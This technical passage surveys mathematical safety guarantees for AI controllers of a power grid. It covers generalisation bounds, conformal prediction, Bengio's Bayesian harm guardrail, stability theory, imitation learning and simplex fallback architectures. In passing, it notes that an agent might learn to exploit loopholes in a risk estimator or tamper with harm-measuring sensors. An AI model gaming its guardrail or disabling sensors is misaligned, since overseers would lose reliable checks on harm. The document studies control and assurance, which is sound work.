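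Dziugaite and Roy instead used a PAC-Bayes bound, which concerns a probability distribution Q over networks. It roughly replaces L ln 2 with the KL divergence between Q and a distribution P that the researchers fix before they see the data. If a wide region around the trained weights works about as well as the weights themselves, Q can be broad and the divergence small. They searched for the best Q by gradient descent on the bound itself. For a two-class version of MNIST, where guessing is wrong half the time, they proved error rates of at most 16–22%.

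A simple test on held-out images gave about 3%. A developer who needs a number for a safety case should therefore usually hold back some data, because a bound from a test on fresh examples does not get looser as the network gets more complex. Generalisation bounds are more useful for explaining why learning works.

Later bounds cover much larger networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) mentions a bound of 40.9% on the error of an image classifier for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, but only by compressing the models so severely that they wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language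 Models*, counted individual tokens as data instead of whole documents. Tokens in a text are not independent, but the proof doesn't require them to be. The much larger count allowed milder compression, and their bounds cover LLaMA2-70B, a model that people used in practice.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current bounds for billion-parameter models. It describes a network by its training instead of its parameters. A student model generates candidate texts from a shared random seed, and a teacher model selects which of them the student trains on. Anyone with the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the student, and the selections take bits only where the teacher and student differ. This description takes about one bit per parameter, whereas the previous best bounds relied on four. The bounds apply to the student, not the teacher.

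In their formula, with 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one bit per parameter adds at least 0.64 to the training loss, and four bits add at least 2.0. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. With an increase of 0.64, the geometric average of this probability could be about half of what it was in training, and with an increase of 2.0, less than a seventh. Qiu and colleagues also find that the bound tightens as models grow. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only about 11 to a sum that is around 700 million for a billion parameters.

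These are real guarantees, but they cover average prediction loss on text from the training source. A disastrous mistake on one token in a million, with a loss of 20, raises that average by 0.00002, which is about 1/30,000 of the slack in the bound.

Some newer work measures things closer to safety. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the reward for a model's generated answers, and needs to describe only the changes that further training made to the pretrained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of models that grade outputs. Such a judge could review far more of the grid's histories than people can, which would help with η. But if η is one in a million, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless histories raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real case.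 The guarantee also assumes that the histories are independent draws from one distribution.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each forecast, whatever model made it. Suppose we have 999 past demand forecasts that were not used to train the model, and we record how far each one missed. If the next forecast comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 errors, so it exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/1,000. An interval that extends above and below the forecast by the largest past error therefore contains the true demand with probability at least 99.9%. More generally, to get coverage of at least 1 − a from n past errors, we rank them from smallest to largest and use the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

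The proof requires only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. A bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with wider intervals.

This coverage is an average over possible sets of past errors and over kinds of cases. An engineer has only one set of past errors, and for a particular set of 999, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the coverage is at least 99.7%. If dangerously cold evenings make up 0.1% of all periods, the intervals could also miss on every one of them without breaking the guarantee.

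Misses accumulate when a system relies on many intervals in a row. If each interval has 99.9% coverage, the union bound allows a 29% chance of at least one miss in a day of 288 forecasts, and over a year the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Treating each day as a single case and recording only its largest error avoids this. Then 999 days of records give 99.9% coverage for a whole day, provided the days are exchangeable. The guarantee no longer depends on the number of steps, but each data point takes a day to collect.

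*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) also computes its bound from whole runs, in this case of a neural network that imitates a slower, optimising controller. The method samples starting states and follows each run until it reaches a target region. A run counts as safe only if the network's largest deviation from the optimal controls stays below a set limit. The share of safe runs gives a lower bound, at a chosen confidence, on the probability that a new run from the same distribution of starting states is safe.

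If new cases come from a distribution within total variation distance d of the calibration distribution, the probability of a miss rises by at most d. Calibrating on simulated days therefore brings back the model term. With ε = 0.0001, a simulated coverage of 99.9% per day guarantees only 97.1% on the real grid. Engineers who know how the mix of cases has changed can reweight the old errors to match. Adaptive methods instead widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them after successes. They control the long-run share of misses under almost any conditions, but they still allow many misses in one bad week.

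A controller that acts on its forecasts affects which cases come next, so its future data are generally not exchangeable with its past data. Guarantees for an agent that learns while it acts need an argument that does not assume exchangeability.

### A Bayesian guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) provides a bound learned from data. It uses a probability distribution over world models, called theories. Each theory i has a prior probability P(i), which Bayes' rule updates as observations arrive, and predicts a probability of harm h_i for any action the agent proposes. A guardrail should block the action if the true theory, i*, gives it too high a probability of harm. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on the probability of harm under i*.

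Suppose one of several theories is right, but we don't know which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the right one. Relying only on the theory that predicts the most harm would be safe, but someone can always come up with a theory that predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues look for rules in between, which consider a theory's prediction of harm only if the data leave that theory plausible.

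One bound assumes independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) observations. The method multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then selects the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the selected theory's predicted probability of harm is at least the true one. This is because the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, so any theory with a higher product must predict a higher probability of harm. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough, so an engineer can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

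It also requires the true theory to be on the list. Suppose the only two candidate theories are that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. The probabilities will then swing forever between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

### Paying δ once

Without the i.i.d. assumption, the true theory may never become the most probable, but it is unlikely ever to become very improbable. Let W be 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. Each observation multiplies W by the probability that all the theories together gave to that observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. Averaging this ratio means weighting each possible observation by its true probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of probabilities that is at most 1. So W is a supermartingale,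 meaning that it doesn't rise on average, whatever the agent does.

Ville's inequality states that a supermartingale that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/k of *ever* reaching k times its starting value. For example, a gambler in a fair casino has at most a 1/20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, however long they play. If the chance were higher, playing until they had £20 and then leaving would make a profit on average. With k = 1/δ, the probability of the true theory stays above δ·P(i*) at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. This guardrail's error bound counts δ only once, whereas the shield that relied on fresh samples added a new δ at each step.

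An immediate consequence is the weaker of two bounds. If w_i is the current probability of theory i, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

true probability of harm ≤ max over i of w_i h_i / (δ P(i*)).

With 1,024 theories of equal prior probability and δ = 0.05, the factor 1/(δ P(i*)) is 20 × 1,024 = 20,480. Before any data arrive, each w_i is 1/1,024, so the bound is 20 times the highest probability of harm that any theory predicts, and it is vacuous if that probability is 5% or more. Learning can loosen the bound, because once the agent is nearly certain of the true theory, the bound is about 20,480 times the true probability of harm. It is then informative only for actions with a risk below about 0.005%.

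The stronger bound has no such factor. With the theories ranked by current probability, the plausible set contains each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is below δ·P(i*), the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. For the 1,024 theories, α must be below about 0.00005.

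The drawback is that dangerous but wrong theories leave the set slowly. Here, a wrong theory must become about 20,000 times less probable than the true one before it is removed. For a world model whose prior probability is 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description in bits, the required evidence grows in proportion to L. This is the same complexity penalty as in the generalisation bounds. Gathering that much evidence is practical if the theories make clearly different predictions in ordinary operation, but a wrong theory that differs only in a rare emergency may stay in the set for decades.

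Some competing theories can never be ruled out safely. One theory may define harm as actual harm, and another as harm that the sensors record. Both make the same predictions while the sensors work, so the data can't separate them, and both stay in the plausible set if they were plausible to begin with. A guardrail that uses the highest harm prediction from that set can then block an action that would disable the sensors, as long as tampering is harmful under the first theory.

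### Deaths and over-caution in the experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten binary features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The agent prefers arms with a high expected reward, but a reward above a certain threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

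The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, which led to few deaths but little reward, and rejected few actions when α was close to 1, which led to frequent deaths. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the predicted harm over all theories and has no such guarantee. The i.i.d. version was about as cautious as the strictest settings. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory had a high death rate when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm.

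That last result follows from the length of the episode. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps dies with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 0.93. Counting δ only once doesn't help, because the bound covers the risk of one action at a time. To keep the grid's yearly risk below 0.1%, a guardrail would have to limit the risk of each decision to about 10⁻⁸.

A rough calculation explains much of the over-caution. If two theories differ by 1 in the mean reward they predict for an arm, each pull changes their relative probability by a factor of about 1.6 on average. Reaching a factor of 20,480 therefore takes about 20 of the episode's 25 pulls. More experience would presumably make the guardrail less cautious, although this experiment doesn't test that.

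Raising α to get more reward can make the bound too low for risky actions. In a separate test with random actions and no guardrail, the bound for large α exceeded the true probability of harm much more often than the theory promised, but the safer actions accounted for this high overall rate. For actions with a true risk of 50%, large values of α usually gave an underestimate.

### When a neural network estimates the bound

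A computer can calculate every probability exactly for 1,024 theories but not for realistic world models, where Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate the probabilities and search for the cautious theory. They list the effect of the resulting errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, has since developed the approach further. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learns to approximate the Bayesian probabilities, with a guardrail that withholds answers when they would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones of similar accuracy,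 multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The paper argues that both numbers are small but acknowledges that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

In one of its examples, the result depends heavily on whether mistakes are independent. To harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, a predictor might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if the mistakes are independent, but 1% if the same flaw causes them all. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without it the example gives little reason to expect a tiny share.

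*Safety from Honesty* leaves the approximation problem open. It handles estimation errors with safety margins and abstention, but leaves corrections for limited data and computing power to future work. It also treats the sum of many small risks as a separate condition, because answers that each pass the guardrail may together do too much harm. Developers therefore have to check the total or divide a risk budget among the answers. For the grid, that budget was about 10⁻⁸ per decision. A margin has to be smaller than the limit it protects, so the network's estimates of harm would have to be accurate to within 10⁻⁸.

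## Feedback systems that damp or amplify error

A bound on the error in a single step leaves open what happens to that error afterwards. Let e(t) be the distance between the model's prediction and the real state after t steps, such as the gap in gigawatts between the predicted and the real load on a power line. Suppose each step multiplies the existing gap by at most λ and adds a new error of at most w:

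e(t+1) ≤ λe(t) + w.

If the gap starts at zero, it is at most w(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(t−1)) after t steps. With w = 0.01, or 10 megawatts, the bounds are:

| λ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1,378 | none |

After ten steps, the bounds in the four cases are still similar. After a hundred, the bound for λ = 1.1 exceeds what a power line could carry, while the bound for λ = 0.9 has settled at 0.1. For any λ below 1, the limit is w/(1 − λ). Doubling w doubles this limit, which is graceful degradation, but raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten.

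### Damping turns small errors into a margin

A system contracts if λ is below 1 for every pair of nearby states, so that two runs of the system move closer together. To see why this limits model error, let f be one step of the real grid under the policy, and m one step of the model under the same policy. If the real state is x and the modelled state is y, the gap after the next step is at most

|f(x) − m(x)| + |m(x) − m(y)|.

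The left-hand part is the model's one-step error at the real state, which is at most w. The right-hand part is at most λ times the previous gap if the model contracts. Engineers can therefore prove λ from the model alone, and they need evidence about the real grid only for w.

This gives useful guarantees where the combined inequality gives none. A model that always misses the load by 10 megawatts has an ε of 1, so the model term is vacuous after a single step. But if λ is 0.9, the predicted load stays within 100 megawatts of the real one indefinitely. For a line rated at 2,000 megawatts, the verifier can check that the modelled load stays below 1,900, which keeps the real load below 2,000 but reserves 5% of the line's capacity as a safety margin.

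The horizon still matters for large errors. A failure that the model leaves out could cause a one-step error far above w. If this happens with probability at most p per step, the model term becomes 1 − (1 − p)^T, which still grows with the horizon T. Contraction keeps small routine errors from adding to this term, but not rare large ones. It does shorten the effects of large errors. At λ = 0.9, a gap of one gigawatt shrinks to less than 10 megawatts in 44 steps, or under four hours, ignoring routine errors added along the way.

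Control engineers usually express such results as input-to-state stability. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a form in which the size of the state after k steps is at most Mλ^k plus an amount that depends only on the largest disturbance, where M is a constant and λ is below 1. The standard proof replaces the distance in the earlier recursion with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, apart from what the disturbance adds.

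Incremental stability compares two runs of a system instead of one run and a resting point. The exponential version requires that, after t steps, the effect of an error is at most Cλ^t times the error's original size. The constant C, which is at least 1, allows errors to grow before they fade. With C = 5, the limit for λ = 0.9 and w = 0.01 rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

Learned models make this property harder to prove. Some earlier designs that combined learning with safety limits could show only that two runs come within a fixed distance of each other, and that distance could be too large to be useful. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) removes this fixed distance from the guarantee. Its method estimates the unknown part of the dynamics from noisy measurements, then changes coordinates so that the edge of the safe region lies infinitely far away. Any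 run that stays bounded in the new coordinates therefore stays safe in the old ones.

The guarantee holds with probability at least (1 − δ)^n, where n is the number of state variables. Unlike the footnote's similar formula, this one doesn't depend on the number of steps. With δ = 0.01, a system with two variables is safe indefinitely with 98% confidence. However, the method requires at least as many controls as state variables, and exact knowledge of how the controls act. A grid operator has no such control over household demand. Sangeerth and colleagues tested the method in simulations of two small systems, an oscillator and a predator–prey model.

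### Components that feed errors to each other

Suppose one program forecasts demand and another sets electricity prices for customers who can shift their consumption. A wrong forecast leads to wrong prices, and wrong prices shift demand in ways that make the forecast worse. Let E₁ be the forecaster's largest error up to some time and E₂ the pricing program's. Each program makes errors of its own, at most w₁ and w₂, and passes on the other's errors multiplied by a gain, g₁ or g₂:

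E₁ ≤ w₁ + g₁E₂ and E₂ ≤ w₂ + g₂E₁.

Substituting the bound on E₂ into the bound on E₁ gives E₁ ≤ w₁ + g₁w₂ + g₁g₂E₁. If g₁g₂ is below 1, we can solve for E₁:

E₁ ≤ (w₁ + g₁w₂) / (1 − g₁g₂).

The bound doesn't depend on the time chosen, so it holds for the whole run. This result is the small-gain theorem in its simplest form. The loop amplifies errors by a factor of at most 1/(1 − g₁g₂), which is about 1.3 when both gains are 0.5 and about 50 when both are 0.99. If each program's own errors are at most 0.01, the bound on E₁ is 0.02 with gains of 0.5 and 1.0 with gains of 0.99.

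If g₁g₂ is 1 or more, the argument gives no bound, but the loop may still be safe because the argument ignores the direction and timing of errors. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1, but the pricing program's reaction pushes demand back towards the forecast. If the correction acts at once, the total error stays at or below 0.01. If it acts one step late, each error comes back twice as large and in the opposite direction, so the error keeps growing. The gains are the same in both cases, so no bound based on them alone can distinguish the two.

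In a feedback loop, a component that strongly damps errors can compensate for one that amplifies them, whereas in the chain of world model, specification and verifier, no improvement to one stage can make up for a serious weakness in another. Gains of 10 and 0.05 have a product of 0.5, so the loop at most doubles errors. But when the product is close to 1, the guarantee is very sensitive to small errors in the measured gains. If engineers measure both gains as 0.99 and each is really 1% higher, the amplification factor rises from about 50 to about 5,000. If each is 2% higher, the product exceeds 1 and there is no bound.

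Many weak links can add up to a large amplification. If each of 100 components passes 1% of its error to each of the others, the same calculation gives an amplification factor of 100. With 101 components it gives no bound, even though any two of them alone would barely amplify error.

### Finite models of continuous systems

Model checkers work best on systems with finitely many states, but line loads and voltages vary continuously. The natural solution is to place a grid of points over the possible states, calculate where the system moves from each point, and round the result to a nearby point. Each step adds a rounding error, and over a long run this finite model could end up far from the real system.

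Zamani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2013), in *Symbolic Control of Stochastic Systems via Approximately Bisimilar Finite Abstractions*, show that incremental stability prevents this. Leaving out the noise, their argument is that if the real state and its lattice point are at most r apart, then after one step damping has reduced the gap to at most λr and rounding has added at most w. The gap stays within r as long as

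λr + w ≤ r.

By induction, the two then stay within r forever. For λ = 0.9 and w = 0.01, the smallest such r is 0.1, which is the limit from the table. If λ is 1 or more, no r works, however fine the lattice is. For linear systems, a standard numerical test can establish the required stability.

Engineers can then have a computer design a policy for the finite model and transfer it to the real system, adjusting the requirements to allow for r. With random noise, though, Zamani and colleagues' result bounds the average distance at each moment. The actual distance could exceed 100 times that average with a probability of up to 1% at any moment, and over a year the union bound for such events is vacuous. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) treats a bound on this average distance as one of four kinds of guarantee.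 The others fit directly into a bound on harm. They bound the probability that the two runs stay close throughout, or relate the two systems' probabilities of meeting a specification.

The number of lattice points is the main practical obstacle. A lattice with 100 values for each of ten variables has 10²⁰ points, and halving the spacing multiplies this by 1,024. Removing variables first helps. In *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) reduce linear systems with about a thousand variables to systems with a few tens. They prove that the small system's outputs always stay within a fixed distance of the original's. A verifier can then show that the original is safe by checking that the small system's outputs stay at least that far from the unsafe region.

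### Two optimal parts with no guaranteed margin

If λ depends on the whole loop, a proof about one component may no longer hold when that component is connected to another. The classic example comes from aircraft and process control. A linear-quadratic regulator is a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort, assuming the state is known exactly. A Kalman filter produces the best estimate of the state from noisy measurements. Together they form an LQG regulator, the best possible controller for the model with noise.

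The regulator alone keeps the system stable even if the controls have only just over half the effect that the model predicts, or many times that effect. It also tolerates a phase error of up to 60 degrees, which corresponds to a delay of a sixth of an oscillation. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no such margins are guaranteed once the filter supplies the state.

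Doyle proved this using a system with only two state variables. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works through a version of the example in steps of a tenth of a second. Without control, deviations grow by about 10% per step. The optimal loop stays stable only if the real effect of the controls is between 98.02% and 100.07% of the modelled effect, so a motor 0.1% stronger than specified would destabilise the system. The phase margin is 0.07 degrees, about one five-thousandth of an oscillation.

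The regulator and the filter both have the properties proved for them. But the regulator's margins are guaranteed only when it sees the true state, and the filter estimates that state using a copy of the model. If the motor is stronger than in the model, the estimate is wrong, and the regulator responds to the wrong state. Even if v in the combined inequality is as low as any policy can make it in the model, a tiny model error can still make the system fail, because optimality in the model does not limit how quickly performance falls once the model is slightly wrong.

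Doyle's result shows that no margin holds for every LQG regulator, but a particular regulator may have a large margin. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that a controller and filter built from an estimated model keep the real system stable if the model error is below a threshold that depends on the system. So engineers have to calculate the margin for the complete loop they intend to use.

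Robust control made that calculation part of the design. It treats the unknown difference between model and reality as another component in the loop and applies the small-gain condition to it. In Doyle's example, a mismatch of 0.07% is enough for instability, which means the rest of the loop amplifies some signals by a factor of at least about 1,400. A robust design keeps this factor low and accepts somewhat worse performance in the model. One early method, loop transfer recovery, retunes the filter until the full loop regains most of the regulator's margins. UC Berkeley's course notes *ME233 Sp16 CT4 LQG LTR* (2016) trace it to a 1979 paper by Doyle and Stein.

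A flight-control design shows that adding an estimator need not greatly reduce a controller's stability margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) suppresses an unwanted rolling motion by combining a linear-quadratic regulator with an observer that estimates disturbances. The observer does not change the loop at the control inputs, so the regulator's full margins hold there at every flight condition in the design. The margins are smaller at the yaw-rate sensor, where the loop tolerates readings up to about 40 times too large. A competing controller had equally large margins at the flight condition tested, but no guarantee at other conditions.

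### Policies that copy an expert

Learned controllers raise the same problem, because developers measure a policy's errors on data during training, before deploying it in a feedback loop. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human grid dispatcher. The policy's small mistakes can take it to states the expert never visited, where it may make larger ones.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that if a policy departs from the expert's action with probability q at each step, and one departure can spoil the rest of the run, the expected loss over T steps is at most about qT². For q = 0.0001 and a day of 288 five-minute periods, with one decision in each, the bound is about eight periods. Counting only the periods after the departure halves this to about four, the same as for a world model with that error. Later work used a better training objective to reduce the growth from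 T² to T for deterministic experts, as Cao and Xie (2026) summarise in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*.

These results count exact matches with the expert, which is reasonable for chess moves or words. A power station's output is a continuous quantity, and a learned policy will almost never match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner can get within 1/n of a smooth function from n perfect samples and still not match it exactly on any new input. The important questions are then how large the errors are and whether the feedback loop damps them.

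If the loop formed by the learned policy and the real system is incrementally stable, the loss in use is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − λ) times the policy's total error on the expert's own runs, where L is the largest ratio of a change in the policy's action to the change in state that causes it. This factor does not depend on the horizon. For C = 1, L = 1 and λ = 0.9, it is 30.

The learner can't be sure its loop is stable, even if the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems, each with its own expert. The state has two coordinates, and the demonstrations differ from rest in only one. Along that coordinate, both systems and both experts behave identically. With one choice of constants, a deviation of 1 in the other coordinate calls for a correction of −1.5 in one system and +0.875 in the other. Each expert returns its own system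 to rest in one step. If the experts swap systems, deviations grow by a factor of about 2.4 per step.

A learner that has seen only the demonstrations can't tell which system it faces. If it copies the experts in the familiar coordinate and responds linearly in the other, its best compromise is a correction of about −0.31. With that correction, deviations grow by 19% per step in both systems and are more than 5,000 times as large after 50 steps. Both systems are stable without control, so doing nothing would have been safe, but it would not have imitated the experts.

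The paper turns this into a general lower bound. For some families of stable systems with stable experts, if a method learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, its error in use over T steps is at least about 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a fixed ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 1.3 million for 288. If the systems can be unstable without control, the factor is 2^T, and it applies to every kind of policy, provided the state has enough variables. In a simulation of the stable case, the loss in use rose during training while the validation error fell, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

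For guarantee-based proposals, the most relevant condition is that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. If it did, it could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system. A world model is supposed to supply this knowledge, but it has to be right in states that the expert never visited. A model that confuses the two systems has an average error of zero on the demonstrations and an ε of 1 elsewhere.

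### Remedies and what they assume

Better data can remove the ambiguity. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's runs cover the surrounding states densely enough, plain copying works, with an error bound that grows only linearly with the horizon. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to collect such data by adding random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations and recording the actions the expert intended. The learner then sees how the expert recovers from small deviations, including in systems that are unstable without control. Some demonstrations must stay noise-free because noise also shifts the expert's path.

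Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. If the system damps errors by itself, each chunk gives it time to do so before a flawed policy responds to the state again. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the total error in deployment is at most a constant times the training error, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's stability constants. The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback from the policy. In robots, this stability usually depends on a fast low-level controller that tracks position commands.

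*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this assumption on twelve simulated robot tasks. At each tested state, Goyal changed one action slightly, replayed the following actions unchanged, and measured the deviation over 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the deviation clearly shrank by at least half, and as unstable if it clearly at least doubled. Depending on the task and the source of the states, 0% to 5.5% were stable and 3% to 31% were unstable. The rest were in between or too uncertain to classify.

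Over the first eight steps alone, 40% to 85% of states were unstable, because deviations mostly grew early and then levelled off. A single deviation that levels off is not dangerous, but it corresponds to λ = 1 rather than contraction, so repeated errors could still add up. Goyal introduced only one error at a time, so didn't measure this accumulation. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made deviations shrink.

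Zhang and colleagues found that slightly longer chunks greatly improved success on a task in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. But Goyal found that only 1.4% of the states in the demonstrations for that task were stable. So the theorem probably doesn't fully explain why chunking works, and a developer can't infer contraction from good performance.

Two other results from 2026 also give reasons not to judge a controller by its training error. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose learned policy sends commands to a conventional position controller. The bound on failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by the controller's amplification, so a policy with a loss of 0.01 and an amplification of 50 has a worse bound than one with a loss of 0.02 and an amplification of 5. In this analysis, the bounds are tightest for soft, heavily damped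 controllers and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones.

Cao and Xie study policies that choose from a finite list of actions, as many robot models based on language-model designs do. Rounding actions to the list adds an error at every step that more data can't remove. They prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state. Evenly spaced actions satisfy the smoothness condition more reliably than a list learned from data. A learned list can fit the expert's actions closely and still lead to large losses.

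### Where the damping is known

Power grids and vehicles have the structure these results need. Their main variables are measurable, physical laws limit how fast they change, and engineers have built in controllers to damp disturbances. When demand on a grid exceeds supply, for example, the frequency falls and generators automatically increase their output. Lavaei and colleagues list energy and transport networks among the standard applications of their field. For an aircraft, engineers can calculate the margin at each flight condition and correct the design where the margin is too small.

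Even there, the damping usually holds only within a region. A small overload on a line may fade, but a larger one can trip the line and shift its load to neighbouring lines, which may then trip as well. Cao and Xie's definition of stability requires damping only while the actions stay close to the expert's, and it includes a probability that random events push the system out of the stable region anyway. A yearly guarantee has to count those exits, so it depends on p and T again. The robot measurements are another reason for caution, since a machine with well-understood mechanics can still fail to damp errors when its gripper touches an object.

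Nobody has established a comparable structure for the open-ended social effects of an AI system, such as its influence on public opinion or on the balance of power between institutions. There is no agreed list of state variables and no distance measure under which nearby states are similarly harmful. Without these, λ is undefined, so data can't show that it is below 1. Societies correct many errors, but small disturbances can also grow, as they do in bank runs and epidemics.

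Where a growth factor can be defined, it may depend on the AI system itself. Suppose each person who hears a false rumour passes it on to 0.9 others on average. One source leads to about ten people hearing it in total. If the average is 1.1, the rumour keeps spreading until few people are left who haven't heard it. A recommendation system that makes sharing slightly easier could move the factor from 0.9 to 1.1, and measurements from before the change would not show this. Institutions are also linked in many ways, and many weak links can together invalidate a small-gain argument even if each seems negligible.

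If λ might be above 1, a bound can still hold for a short time. With λ = 1.1 and w = 0.01, the error stays below 0.1 for seven steps, or 35 minutes on the grid. To cover a longer period, the operator has to measure the real state again and start a new prediction from there.

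## Short deployment windows, monitors and fallback controllers

Starting each prediction from a fresh measurement keeps old errors from growing, and developers can apply the same idea to a whole guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for only a limited time. When that time ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready, because some controllers, such as a moving car's, can't be safely switched off.

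### What a shorter window changes

A shorter window makes verification easier and tightens v. In the earlier example of a rotating system, the interval bounds grow to about 23,000 megawatts over a single window of fifty steps. Using five windows of ten steps, each starting from an exact measurement, would keep them within 13 megawatts.

The model term doesn't shrink in this way. On the grid, with ε = 0.0001, the model and the world agree throughout one day with probability 0.9999^288, or about 0.972. They agree throughout 365 such days with probability (0.9999^288)^365 = 0.9999^105,120, so the yearly model term is 0.99997, the same as for a single year-long window. Frequent approvals can weaken the guarantee, because each one that relies on fresh data adds its own δ.

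A short window does give operators a chance to stop a policy. Suppose the spread of electric heating makes the demand model wrong in November. A policy approved for a year could run on the wrong model all winter, but if it needed approval every day, the operators could withdraw it the next morning. This helps only if someone notices the mismatch and the harm takes more than a day to occur.

The system also has to end each window in a state from which it can continue safely. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall five metres away satisfies the rule "no collision in the next tenth of a second", but no controller could prevent the crash after that.

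### One simplex cycle

The simplex architecture applies this condition to every action. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems and to update controllers while a system runs. The architecture combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. An action is recoverable if the backup can still keep the system safe afterwards. The advanced controller may take any recoverable action, so nobody has to prove that this controller is safe on its own.

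The backup can be much less capable than the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference fundamental to simplex. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). On the grid, the backup could ignore costs and run extra power stations so there is always ample reserve.

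In the classic design, engineers verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation. On the grid, one five-minute cycle would go like this:

1. The advanced controller reads the current state and proposes an instruction, such as lowering the output of an expensive gas station.
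2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this instruction and then returns the grid to a state with ample reserves.
3. The decision module uses the world model to check that the plan keeps the grid within its limits forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. If the plan passes, it replaces the one stored in the previous cycle. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
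4. The module sends the first instruction of the stored plan to the power stations and removes it from the plan.
5. Demand and equipment respond, the grid reaches a new state, and the next cycle begins.

The safety proof is by induction. The grid starts with a safe plan, and only another safe plan can replace it. After the first instruction of a safe plan is carried out, the rest of the plan is still safe from the next state. The grid therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty. The proof requires a correct decision module and a model that allows for everything that can happen in the world.

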